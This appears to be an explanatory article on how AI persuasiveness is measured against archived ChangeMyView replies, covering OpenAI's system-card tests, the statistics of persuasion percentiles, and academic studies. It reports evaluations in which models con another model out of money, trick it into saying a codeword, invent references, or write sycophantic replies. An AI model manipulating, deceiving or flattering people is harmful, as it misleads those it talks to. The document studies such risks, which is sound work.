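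A delta also doesn't record whether the new view is truer than the old one. A challenger who uses an invented statistic to talk someone out of a correct belief gets the same delta as one who corrects a mistake. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* explicitly takes no position on who is right.

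## How OpenAI scored its models against archived human replies

OpenAI ran the archival test that ChangeMyView's moderators contrasted with the Zurich experiment. It published results in September 2024 in the system card, or safety report, that accompanied o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that reason through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test the following January for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and described the procedure in the same words.

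The test was part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it used to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. Persuasion was one of four kinds of risk that the framework covered at the time, and OpenAI had four tests for it:

- In the ChangeMyView test, people grade AI and human replies to forum posts.
- In Parallel Generation, people pick the more persuasive of two AI-written political messages.
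- In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.
- In MakeMeSay, a model tries to make GPT-4o say a codeword without realizing what the codeword is.

Only the ChangeMyView test compares AI writing with human writing, so OpenAI relied almost entirely on it when concluding that these models had "human-level persuasion capabilities". OpenAI's overview of Parallel Generation also mentions humans, but the procedure it describes uses only AI messages.

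### The procedure

OpenAI describes five steps:

1. Collect existing posts from the forum, such as the one about taking off shoes.

2. Collect "existing persuasive human responses" to serve as the human baseline.

3. Prompt the models to write replies that try to persuade the original poster.

4. Show human evaluators the original post with either a human or an AI reply, and have them grade how persuasive the reply is from 1 to 5, using a custom rubric.

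5. Collect 3,000 of these evaluations and compare the scores of the AI and human replies.

Suppose one evaluator reads the post about shoes with an archived reply about guests who have foot pain, and gives the reply a 3. Another evaluator reads the same post with a model's reply, which raises the same exception and suggests keeping spare slippers by the door. This evaluator gives the reply a 4, so the AI reply beats the human one.

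If OpenAI used deltas, it used them in step 2, to decide which human replies counted as persuasive. Steps 3 to 5 don't involve deltas.

OpenAI writes that the test "aims to directly measure persuasiveness and argumentative reasoning", although the evaluators only judge replies meant for somebody else. In its overview of the four tests, OpenAI describes a narrower aim, which is to find out how well the models devise "an effective rebuttal or novel argument". The grades seem better suited to this aim, because a careful reader can probably judge a rebuttal without sharing the view it rebuts.

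### The scores

OpenAI reports the results as persuasion percentiles, where 50% means that AI and human replies do equally well. The September 2024 figures cover two versions of some models. One is a research model trained to be helpful and not to refuse requests, and the other also has the safety training that OpenAI gives its public models.

| Model | Persuasion percentile |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% |
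| o1-mini, without safety training | 68.4% |
| o1-mini, with safety training | 69.5% |
| o1-preview, without safety training | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% |
| o1-preview, with safety training | 81.8% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of these models, scored about the same as the human replies, and GPT-4o scored far higher. After that, scores rose less clearly. The o1 models were much better than GPT-4o at mathematics and science, but o1-mini scored about nine points lower on this test, and o1-preview scored higher or lower depending on the version. Either better reasoning does little to make a short reply seem more persuasive, or the evaluators couldn't detect the improvement.

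o1-preview scored six points higher on the ChangeMyView test with safety training than without it, which is a little surprising. Safety training had the opposite effect in MakeMePay, where GPT-4o gave money to the research version of o1-preview in 25.8% of conversations and to the safety-trained version in 11.6%. OpenAI attributes that drop mainly to refusals, since the safety-trained models often declined to play a con artist. A model has less reason to refuse to argue about shoes, which could explain why the ChangeMyView score didn't fall, but not why it rose, and OpenAI doesn't explain the rise.

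It also doesn't give a margin of error when it describes the test. The 3,000 evaluations could be for each model or for all of them together. If 3,000 is the total and OpenAI divided them evenly among the six AI versions and the human replies, each of the seven groups had about 430.

As a check on the results, OpenAI compared the models' ranking with their ranking in Parallel Generation and found the two "strikingly similar". In both tests, o1-preview with safety training came first, followed by GPT-4o and then o1-preview without safety training. This is some evidence that the ChangeMyView scores reflect real differences between the models. But the differences in Parallel Generation were small, with people preferring the top model's messages to GPT-4o's only about 54% of the time. Both tests also depend on readers' impressions, so if readers favor a certain style whether or not it persuades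 anyone, the same models would come out ahead in both.

In September 2024, OpenAI put GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini at roughly 70–80%. In January 2025, it put GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1 (the full model that followed o1-preview) at roughly 80–90%. GPT-4o is in both groups, so newer models can't fully explain the rise. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of its live models, so GPT-4o itself may have improved between the two tests. The evaluators or the human replies may also have changed, since OpenAI doesn't state whether it reused them.

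OpenAI ran both human-judged tests on a near-final version of o3-mini rather than the released model, and decided that the results remained valid after some small further training. That seems reasonable for a test whose scores are reported only to the nearest ten points.

### The 95th percentile and the "Medium" rating

OpenAI treated the 95th percentile as the mark of "clear superhuman performance" and reported in both cards that no model had reached it. The September card wrote this condition with an ordinary "greater than" sign, while the January card used a double sign, which normally means "much greater than". The difference may be only a matter of typing, but with scores already between 80% and 90%, an exact threshold would have been useful.

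The framework had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI rated o1-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini Medium for persuasion. Under its own rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safety measures, so a High rating for persuasion would have blocked its release.

OpenAI's Preparedness team used the tests as indicators, and a Safety Advisory Group examined the evidence further if a model met or approached a threshold, so a percentile didn't determine the rating on its own. OpenAI doesn't state in its discussion of persuasion which percentile would have suggested High risk. It says it rated the models Medium because they wrote arguments about as persuasive as human ones on the same topics but did not outperform "top human writers". Nothing in the procedure shows that OpenAI recruited any top writers, so it seems to have inferred this comparison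 from the percentile.

According to Ars Technica's article *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit*, a model at the Critical level could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. Even a score of 99% on the ChangeMyView test wouldn't show that a model could do this, because the evaluators grade arguments without having to act on them, and many of the posts are presumably about harmless topics such as shoes.

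The test is more relevant to a less dramatic worry in the same article, that AI could produce, at almost no cost, arguments as strong as those that take a person considerable effort to write. Somebody who wanted to flood a forum with comments would only need a model that matched ordinary members, not a superhuman one. If the evaluators' grades are reliable, GPT-3.5 had already reached that level.

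OpenAI also cautions that its results are lower bounds, because better prompts or additional training could bring out more of a model's ability. It adds that talking to a model repeatedly over weeks or months might affect people in ways that its tests don't capture. Both points are fair, but the percentile could still overstate how persuasive a model is, because evaluators might be easier to impress than an original poster who has written 500 characters defending a view.

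### What OpenAI doesn't describe

In the September card, OpenAI also reports a test in which biologists judged AI and human answers to questions about biological threats. It describes this test in more detail than the ChangeMyView comparison.

| | Biology comparison | ChangeMyView test |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 44 biology experts | "Human evaluators" |
| Amount of data | 5,575 comparisons | 3,000 evaluations |
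| Human answers | Drawn at random from the three highest-scoring expert answers | "Existing persuasive human responses" |
| What the judges assessed | Accuracy, ease of understanding and ease of carrying out the procedure | Persuasiveness from 1 to 5, on a custom rubric |
| Differences in style | Adjusted the formatting of expert answers to control for them | Not mentioned |

Some of the missing details would help readers interpret the percentile, and others could change it.

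The evaluators could have been professional raters, crowdworkers or OpenAI staff, and OpenAI doesn't state how many there were. Their opinions could matter as much as their jobs, since a person who already thinks guests should keep their shoes on may find almost any reply to the shoe post persuasive. It's also unclear whether they knew that some replies were AI-written. Knowing this might have made them suspicious of fluent prose.

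What a grade of 4 means depends on the rubric. It might reward clear structure, politeness, evidence or a new idea, and models may be better at some of these than others. It might or might not require evaluators to check facts. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that o1-preview sometimes made up plausible references when users asked for sources and it couldn't search the internet. An evaluator with many replies to grade might miss a made-up link that an original poster would discover by clicking on it.

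OpenAI doesn't publish the prompts it gave the models either. A plain request to change the poster's mind might produce a different reply from a prompt that explains what a delta is or asks the model to sound like a forum member. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it handled refusals. By January it had trained its reasoning models to refuse some political persuasion tasks, and ChangeMyView has many political posts. OpenAI may have left those posts out, given the refusals low grades, or found that the models answered anyway.

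Ties must have been common, because the scale has only five grades. OpenAI defines the percentile as the probability that evaluators rate the AI reply *more* persuasive, which suggests that a tie doesn't count as a win. But then GPT-3.5's score of almost exactly 50% would mean that it won about half of its comparisons and lost fewer, since some would be ties. OpenAI may instead have counted a tie as half a win, as researchers often do.

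Of the details OpenAI leaves out, reply length is the most likely to affect the results, since longer replies tended to win in Tan and colleagues' pairs. OpenAI doesn't report how long its models' replies were, whether it set a limit, or whether it compared them with human replies of similar length. It probably should have, since outside testers it asked to look for problems noted that o1-preview was more convincing than GPT-4o in some areas because it gave more detailed answers. Readers would need scores with and without a control for length to know whether the models scored well only because they wrote more.

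The models may also have seen the posts during training. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit content, and the September card lists public web data among the training material. A model that had read a thread might remember which argument won. OpenAI doesn't state how old the posts were or whether it removed them from the training data.

### Which human replies the models beat

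TechCrunch and Ars Technica reported on the test in early 2025. The Ars Technica headline, that OpenAI's models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users, implies that the models competed against ordinary members of the site. Press coverage likewise described the test as a comparison with a random reply from an everyday Redditor.

This seems to conflict with step 2, in which OpenAI collects "persuasive" human responses. That most naturally means replies that had won deltas, particularly since OpenAI explains just beforehand that successful replies receive one. If so, the human baseline consists of the small minority of replies that changed an original poster's mind, and a score of 82% is much more impressive than it appears from the headline.

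But "persuasive" could also mean only that the replies were attempts to persuade, rather than jokes or clarifying questions. OpenAI describes the percentile as a comparison with "a randomly selected human response" and as a rough measure of where the models rank "relative to humans". Those phrases fit a broad sample of replies better than a sample of winners. If OpenAI had used only winners, it would probably have said that its models beat the most successful people on the forum, which is a stronger claim than "human-level".

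GPT-3.5's score might suggest that the human replies came from the broader sample, but it could also have scored that well against only replies that had won deltas. The evaluators weren't the people who had awarded those deltas, and they may have preferred GPT-3.5's tidy paragraphs to a blunt reply that raised the one point that mattered to the original poster.

OpenAI doesn't mention deltas in the steps, so both readings remain possible. Either way, the headline would need correcting. The test compares replies, and some members write hundreds while others write one, so beating 82% of replies doesn't necessarily mean beating 82% of the people who wrote them. Those people were also ChangeMyView members, who may argue better or worse than Reddit users in general.

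### What replaced the test

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, less than a month after o3-mini. OpenAI again gave its model a Medium rating for persuasion, but the system card no longer included the ChangeMyView test or Parallel Generation, only MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

OpenAI wrote that it was "reconsidering" how to assess persuasion risks in the real world. It said these risks depend on how somebody personalizes content, distributes it at scale and presents it over time, as well as on the ability to write persuasively. The influence operations it had detected on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. A test in which an evaluator reads one reply to a stranger's post doesn't measure any of these factors.

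OpenAI doesn't explicitly give this as its reason for dropping the test, but it seems the most likely one. The test may also have become less useful. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini had all scored between 80% and 90%, so it no longer separated new models well. Collecting thousands of human grades also takes longer than running an automated game.

The two remaining tests didn't address the concern any better, because the target in both was GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its MakeMePay conversations, often by asking for only $2 or $3 of the $100 that GPT-4o had to give away, and it won 72% of its MakeMeSay games. These results show that GPT-4.5 could manipulate another model in a short exchange, but not how it would do with a person. In the summary, OpenAI no longer described the model's persuasion as "human-level" and wrote instead that GPT-4.5 had achieved state-of-the-art performance on these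 tests.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since compared AI systems directly with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The researchers gave the experts preparation time and £1,000 cash bonuses, but the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. In one study, the AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

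These were live conversations with newer systems, so they don't show that OpenAI was wrong in January 2025 when it reported that o3-mini did not outperform top human writers, but that statement shouldn't be quoted as a description of AI today. Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human response speed and message length. If the same is true of single written replies, part of the lead that OpenAI measured over archived human replies may have come from length.

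## What the reported persuasion percentile means

To calculate a persuasion percentile, researchers pair every AI reply with every human reply and count how often the AI reply has the higher grade. With *A* for the AI grade and *H* for the human grade, as before, the percentile is

100 × P(*A* > *H*)

Statisticians call P(*A* > *H*) the probability of superiority. A close relative, the Mann–Whitney effect, also gives half credit for ties. Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, define it as

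θ = P(*X* < *Y*) + ½ P(*X* = *Y*)

where *X* comes from the first group and *Y* from the second. Here *X* would be a human grade and *Y* an AI grade. The name comes from the Mann–Whitney test, whose *U* statistic gives the AI one point for each pair it wins and half a point for each tie. Dividing *U* by the number of pairs gives θ. The AUC that Tan and colleagues used to score their predictions about posters is the same quantity, applied to a model's scores instead of grades.

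The statistic suits a 1-to-5 scale because it depends only on the order of the grades. An evaluator who gives one reply a 4 and another a 3 prefers the first, but the difference between a 3 and a 4 may not equal the difference between a 1 and a 2. Schüürhuis and colleagues argue that averages don't measure effects meaningfully for ratings like these.

### A worked example

Suppose evaluators give human and AI replies the following grades. The last two columns show how a reply with each grade compares with the human replies.

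| Grade | Share of human replies | Share of AI replies | Human replies it beats | Human replies it ties with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 90% | 10% |

The AI's chance of winning a random pair is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.68

and its chance of a tie is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.21

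From the same evaluations, the AI therefore scores 68% if only outright wins count and 78.5% if ties count as half.

Real ratings can produce a gap of similar size. Schüürhuis and colleagues reprint data from a surgical trial in which 22 treated patients and 19 untreated ones rated their pain from 1 to 5. Pairing each treated patient with each untreated one gives 418 pairs. The treated patient had less pain in 312 pairs and the same score in 76, so the treatment scores about 75% if only wins count and 84% if each tie counts as half a win.

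The tie rule also changes what 50% means. If AI replies received exactly the same spread of grades as the human replies in the example, 26% of pairs would tie and the AI would win 37%, which would be its score under the strict rule. An AI that scored 50% under that rule would be well ahead of the humans. If ties count as half, equally good replies always score 50%.

The grading scale also limits how high an AI can score. An AI that received a 5 every time would still tie with the 10% of human replies that also got a 5, so it would score 90% under the strict rule and 95% with half credit. OpenAI treated a score above 95% as the sign of clear superhuman performance, which no AI could reach with these human grades, however persuasive it was. A score above 95% is possible only if fewer than 10% of human replies get a 5 with half credit, or fewer than 5% under the strict rule. OpenAI hasn't published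 its grades, so readers can't tell whether its test had this problem.

### What the percentile doesn't measure

A score of 78.5% means that evaluators rated the AI reply higher than the human reply in 78.5% of pairs. It doesn't measure how many readers would change their minds, because an AI reply can be rated higher without persuading anybody. If evaluators gave every human reply a 1 and every AI reply a 2, the AI would score 100% even though they considered all of its replies weak.

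The percentile doesn't measure the size of the AI's lead either, because more consistent grades can raise it as much as a larger lead can. In the worked example, the AI's average grade is 4.1 and the humans' is 3.0, a difference of 1.1. If every AI reply got a 4 and every human reply got a 3 instead, the difference would shrink to 1.0 but the percentile would rise to 100%.

OpenAI roughly interprets the score as a rank among humans, and this can be made precise if ties count as half. Appendix S1 of *Who's Winning?* (2026), a paper on medical trials, cites a description of the Mann–Whitney effect as one half plus the expected difference in quantile (position in a ranking) between two groups. The score is therefore the average position of the AI replies among the human ones.

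In the worked example, an AI reply with a 3 is at the 50th percentile of human replies, because it beats 30% of them and ties with 40%. A reply with a 4 is at the 80th percentile and one with a 5 is at the 95th. The average is

0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 95 = 78.5

The AI in this example writes some ordinary replies and some excellent ones. Another AI could get the same score with replies that are all fairly good. The first AI would be more useful to someone who planned to generate 20 replies and post only the best.

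### Replies and authors

An AI's percentile among replies can differ greatly from its percentile among the people who wrote them. Suppose 95 occasional members write one reply each and five experts write five each, for a total of 120 replies. An AI that beats every occasional member and loses to every expert beats 95 of the 120 replies (79%) and 95 of the 100 people (95%).

The experts wrote about a fifth of the replies but make up only a twentieth of the authors, so the AI can score well by either count without beating any of them. On the real forum, highly successful challengers are even rarer. Among the participants in the experiment that hid delta totals, an AI could lose to everyone with 40 or more deltas and still beat almost 99% of the group. (A direct comparison with the best human replies is a different test.)

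Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients contribute different numbers of measurements. In *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Effects for Clustered Data*, Liu and Harrar (2022) describe studies of gum disease that examine each tooth. Patients with poor oral health tend to have fewer teeth left, so counting every tooth equally gives those patients too little weight.

They illustrate the difference with an artificial example in which each patient contributes either two or seven measurements. The Mann–Whitney effect is 0.75 when patients are weighted equally and 0.40 when measurements are, so the choice of weighting reverses the direction of the result. To weight patients equally, they draw one measurement at random from each patient, calculate the effect, and average over all possible draws. Researchers could do the same with one reply per challenger to estimate a percentile among challengers.

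The count of replies is still the right one for judging how AI replies would compare with what people usually read on the forum.

### One thread or many

Researchers can compare an AI reply with the human replies in the same thread, or they can pool all the threads and compare it with human replies to other posts as well. Taken literally, OpenAI's definition describes pooling, because it compares a random AI reply with a random human one. Here are some invented grades for three posts:

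| Post | Human reply | AI reply |
|---|---|---|
| Taking off shoes | 1 | 5 |
| Speed limits | 3 | 2 |
| Taylor Swift | 4 | 3 |

The human reply is better in two of the three threads, so the AI scores 33% within threads. Pooling the replies produces nine pairs, of which the AI wins five and ties one, for a score of 61% with half credit for the tie. The AI's excellent reply about shoes also beats the human replies about speed limits and Taylor Swift, even though those replies address different topics.

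This kind of disagreement between a group comparison and the effect on most individuals is called Hand's paradox. *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) gives a medical example in which a treatment greatly helps the sickest 31% of patients and slightly harms the rest. A random treated patient does better than a random untreated one 65% of the time, even though most patients would be better off without the treatment. In *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, Greenland, Fay and Brittain (2020) criticize an article that recommended using the group comparison to judge whether a treatment will help a particular patient.

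Pooling can also make an AI look worse. Suppose half the posts are easy to argue against, and on these the human reply gets a 4 and the AI reply a 5. On the other half, the human reply gets a 1 and the AI reply a 2. The AI reply scores higher in every thread, but its pooled score is only 75%, because its replies to the hard posts score lower than human replies to the easy ones.

Doctors usually can't observe how the same patient would have done both with and without a treatment, so *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) proposes comparing patients who share the same characteristics. Comparison is easier in an archival test because the same post can have both a human reply and an AI reply.

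This comparison is still imperfect because OpenAI showed evaluators a post with either a human or an AI reply. A difference in scores within one thread could therefore mean only that the AI reply's evaluator was more generous. Researchers could reduce this problem by having several people grade each reply.

They could also control for differences between the replies themselves. *Estimating conditional Mann-Whitney effects using pseudo-observation-based regression* (2026) describes a model that estimates the Mann–Whitney effect for chosen characteristics of each group. A similar model that used word count as the characteristic could estimate how often an AI reply would score higher than a human reply of the same length.

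### Why 3,000 ratings can be worth fewer

If the 3,000 ratings in the worked example are independent and split equally between AI and human replies, the variance formula from Schüürhuis and colleagues gives a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval around 78.5% would then run from 76.9% to 80.1%.

But ratings aren't independent if several evaluators grade the same reply. Ten people who grade one excellent reply about shoes will probably all give it a high grade. Their ratings give a better estimate of how good that reply is, but little information about the AI's replies to other posts. Statisticians call a group of related ratings like this a cluster.

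If each reply receives *m* ratings and the correlation between ratings of the same reply is *ρ*, then *N* ratings are worth roughly

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 300 replies and 10 ratings for each, the results are:

| Correlation *ρ* | Equivalent independent ratings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 76.9% to 80.1% |
| 0.3 | about 810 | 75.5% to 81.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 73.6% to 83.4% |

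In the last row, all ten evaluators always agree, so the nine extra ratings of each reply add nothing.

Miller (2024) found effects of this size in real tests of AI models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. One reading test asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. The standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent, and about three times as large, 1.34 points, when he accounted for questions sharing a passage.

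Grades for replies to the same post are also related, but this can make a comparison more precise. An easy post may raise the grades of both the AI reply and the human reply, and much of that effect cancels out when researchers compare the two. Miller recommends comparing AI models question by question for the same reason.

A cluster bootstrap can handle both effects. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides software that resamples whole clusters in this way. For an archival test, the steps would be:

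1. Draw posts at random from the test until there are as many as in the original set. Some posts will appear more than once and others not at all.

2. For each post drawn, keep all its replies and all their ratings.

3. Calculate the percentile from these ratings.

4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If each evaluator grades replies to many posts, one strict evaluator can affect the grades in many threads. Resampling only the posts would miss this, so researchers should resample the evaluators too.

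Rankings of AI models need the same care. In OpenAI's September 2024 results, o1-preview with safety training scored 3.7 points above GPT-4o. If each score had a standard error of 0.8 points and the errors were independent, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. If the standard error were instead about 2.5 points, as the widest interval in the table above implies, chance could easily explain it.

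Even large tests may not separate similar models. Chandrahas reanalyzed the published scores of nine models on a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant. He had only the total scores, and a question-by-question comparison might have found more of the gaps significant.

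### What a fuller report would contain

A fuller report on the worked example might look like this, with more invented figures for the threads and evaluators:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Wins, ties and losses | 68%, 21% and 11% |
| Percentile, with ties as half | 78.5% |
| Mean grades | 4.1 for AI, 3.0 for humans |
| Within-thread result | AI ahead in 105 of 150 threads, level in 15 |
| Amount of data | 3,000 ratings by 60 evaluators, covering 300 replies to 150 posts |
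| 95% interval, allowing for clusters | 75.5% to 81.5% |

The mean difference helps readers judge the size of the lead, but it treats every step on the scale as equal. Researchers should therefore also publish the share of replies that received each grade. This takes only ten numbers for two groups and lets readers apply either tie rule.

None of this requires more ratings than OpenAI collected, as long as researchers record who graded each reply and which post it answered.

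## Academic comparisons of machine-written and human replies

OpenAI reported its percentiles without the underlying prompts or grades. University researchers have made similar comparisons on archived ChangeMyView posts and described them in more detail, so readers can more easily see what the results depend on.

### Early argument-writing programs

Hua and Wang (2018), in *Neural Argument Generation Augmented with Externally Retrieved Evidence*, trained a neural network to write counterarguments to political posts on the forum. Given a post, their program searches Wikipedia for relevant sentences, produces key phrases as talking points, and writes an argument from them.

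Three fluent English speakers rated the program's arguments on 30 threads from 1 to 5. The program averaged 2.5 for grammar, 1.6 for informativeness and 1.8 for relevance, and sentences copied from Wikipedia scored higher on all three. The judges didn't rate any human replies, which were used only as a reference for automatic scores based on shared words. Human replies would probably have scored much higher, given that the program's argument about voting for Clinton or Trump includes the sentence "The fact is that he's going to happen."

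*Argument Generation with Retrieval, Planning, and Realization* (Hua and colleagues, 2019) did include human arguments in its test of CANDELA, a successor to this program. Three judges ranked competing arguments for 40 threads. They put the human argument first in about 76% of evaluations and CANDELA's first in 3.3%, even though CANDELA's arguments were longer, averaging 119 words to the human arguments' 66.

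The human arguments were single paragraphs from root replies that had won a delta or received more upvotes than downvotes. How they were chosen matters because later researchers reused the data.

### Auditing Counterfire

In *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) had newer language models answer 2,000 political posts from the CANDELA data. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2 and Koala-13B, plus versions of GPT-3.5 and Koala with extra training on forum arguments.

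Their prompt asked for an argument of about 120 words against the post, using snippets of evidence that the researchers supplied. It also specified one of three styles:

- Plain replies should use the evidence and be convincing.
- Reciprocity replies should ask questions that draw out the reader's opinions.
- Justification replies should report or check facts, find common ground and give references.

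In one post, a user argues that parents who refuse to vaccinate their children should sign a form accepting responsibility if a child dies. GPT-3.5's reciprocity reply includes a question about how such a contract would work if a child had a rare reaction to the vaccine. Its justification reply calls the proposal misguided and unfair, and defends the parents' freedom to decide.

PaLM 2 argued in favor of the post in about 10% of cases. GPT-3.5 received the best quality ratings, so Verma and colleagues chose it for the comparison with human replies. They collected 10,000 rankings from 1,879 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Human replies had better average ranks in both styles they compared (lower is better):

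| Style | Human replies | GPT-3.5 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 2.24 | 2.93 |
| Justification | 2.19 | 2.56 |

Verma and colleagues also conclude that people preferred reciprocity to justification, but justification has the better average here for both humans and GPT-3.5. If workers ranked the two styles separately, the rows may not be comparable.

Verma and colleagues describe the human replies as "winning counter-arguments", but the CANDELA data included upvoted replies that had never won a delta. Their result is therefore safer to read as a win for well-received human replies than for delta winners.

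Verma and colleagues published a final version in 2025 as *"Reasoning" with Rhetoric*. It covers 38,000 replies and adds newer models, including GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were still less persuasive than the human ones.

### Communicative action theory

Dönmez and Falenska asked whether AI replies use language for the same social purposes as replies that win deltas. They first published the study in July 2025 and posted it again in June 2026. They ran three models in December 2024, all of which were already old at the time.

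The study draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, in which people use language both to pass on information and to reach a shared understanding, which can lead them to cooperate or change their minds. The study focuses on illocutionary intent, or what a speaker is trying to do by saying something. For example, "Your floors must be spotless" could be a compliment or a complaint about a fussy host.

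Dönmez and Falenska measure intent using nine "social dimensions" that other researchers had drawn from the social sciences. *The language of opinion change on social media* had already applied this method to human replies on the forum. The examples below are invented replies to the post about taking off shoes.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sharing ideas or information | "Carpets hold more dirt than wooden floors." |
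| Power | Control over what another person does | "The host makes the rules." |
| Status | Appreciation, gratitude or admiration | "I admire how clean you keep your home." |
| Trust | Willingness to rely on another's judgment | "You know best what your floors can take." |
| Support | Emotional or practical help | "That sounds stressful. Spare slippers might help." |
| Similarity | Shared interests or outlooks | "I hate mopping too." |
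| Identity | Belonging to the same group | "We Canadians always take them off." |
| Fun | Laughter and enjoyment | "Nobody deserves to see my socks." |
| Conflict | Diverging views | "This is a terrible rule." |

The categories are fairly loose. The paper's example of trust is "I understand your perspective", but a challenger who writes this may not intend to rely on the poster's judgment.

### The corpus and the AI replies

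Dönmez and Falenska merged both parts of the Winning Arguments corpus, for a total of 20,626 posts and 1,260,266 comments. They removed entries with missing or deleted text and those of only one or two words, which left 20,151 posts and 1,193,483 comments. They then used a classifier to select the 13,504 posts on social and political topics. The results come from these posts and their comments, so they may not apply to threads on other topics.

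The corpus ends in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT appeared, and even the specialized programs of 2018 and 2019 would have been noticed among its human replies. However, the models may have been trained on the threads, a possibility that Verma and colleagues raise about their own study.

The light cleaning could keep a three-word comment, whereas Tan and colleagues required root replies of at least 50 words for their matched pairs. The comments without deltas therefore probably include many jokes, thanks and side conversations. If delta-winning comments contain more knowledge than these, that may be partly because the winning comments are arguments.

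To choose their models, Dönmez and Falenska had seven models answer 50 posts and scored the replies with argument-quality classifiers. They selected Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 cost about 15 times as much as GPT-3.5, and its scores on the two measures closest to persuasiveness weren't significantly different. Each of the three selected models then wrote one reply to every post using the "one chance" prompt, which the researchers didn't try to improve.

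### How the study measures intent

For each dimension, a classifier scores every sentence in a reply from 0 to 1, and the reply takes the score of its highest-scoring sentence. If that score reaches the 85th percentile, the reply counts as expressing the dimension. One friendly opening sentence can therefore make a reply count as expressing trust.

Longer replies have more sentences and so more chances to reach the cutoff. To compensate, Dönmez and Falenska give them less weight. If *z* is how far a reply's length lies above the average, in standard deviations, a reply that expresses the dimension gets the weight

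1 / (1 + *z*) if *z* ≥ 0

2 − 1 / (1 − *z*) if *z* < 0

A reply of average length has a weight of 1. A reply one standard deviation longer has a weight of 0.5, and one that is one standard deviation shorter has a weight of 1.5. Replies that don't express the dimension have a weight of 0. Half the average weight in a group gives a probability *p* between 0 and 1.

The researchers compare two groups with an odds ratio:

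OR = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)]

They describe a ratio of 1.84 as "84% more likely", but it means the odds are 84% higher, not the probability. If *p*₂ is 0.20, a ratio of 1.84 makes *p*₁ about 0.315, which is 58% higher. The percentages in the next two paragraphs are differences in odds.

### How AI replies differed from delta winners

Human comments that won deltas had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge and 58% higher odds of conveying similarity than other human comments. Comments that expressed none of the nine dimensions were less likely to win.

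Nearly every AI reply expressed trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective", while trust was the second least common dimension among delta winners. The AI replies also had much higher odds of expressing support (+554%), status (+159%), power (+118%) and conflict (+99%). They had lower odds of expressing knowledge (−47%) and similarity (−39%), the two dimensions most strongly associated with winning a delta.

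The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. In an appendix, Dönmez and Falenska compare AI replies with all human comments and find little difference, except that AI replies express more trust and almost always express at least one of the measured qualities. Yet the odds of expressing support are over six times higher for AI replies than for delta-winning comments. These results are hard to reconcile, because delta winners would have to be far less supportive than other commenters, and the paper's discussion of winners doesn't mention this.

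The study also examines whether a reply expresses the same dimension as the post it answers. Human replies were more likely to win deltas when they matched the post in knowledge, power or similarity, but not when they matched it in the other six dimensions. GPT-3.5 matched posts in support, knowledge and similarity more often than delta-winning replies did, while the other two models tended to match less often than those replies.

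The 2026 version calls the AI replies "sycophantic", a word that doesn't appear in the 2025 abstract. Matching a post's dimensions is weak evidence of sycophancy, because a reply can match a fact-heavy post with facts that contradict it.

### Raters preferred GPT-3.5 to delta winners

Dönmez and Falenska then showed people 100 posts, each with one reply that had won a delta and one by GPT-3.5, in random order. The 40 raters lived in the United States, and three of them judged each post and its replies. The raters recorded whether they agreed with the post and with each reply, then chose the reply "more likely to change the opinion holder's view".

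GPT-3.5 won the majority vote in 83 of the 100 cases. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 89%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Raters might simply have chosen the reply they agreed with, and the results allow a check.

| Raters agreed with | Cases | Chose delta winner | Chose GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both replies or neither | 58 | 9 | 49 |
| Only the delta winner | 9 | 6 | 3 |
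| Only GPT-3.5 | 33 | 2 | 31 |

GPT-3.5 won 84% of the cases in the first row, where agreement gave no reason to prefer one reply over the other. So agreement can't explain the overall result, though it may have influenced some choices.

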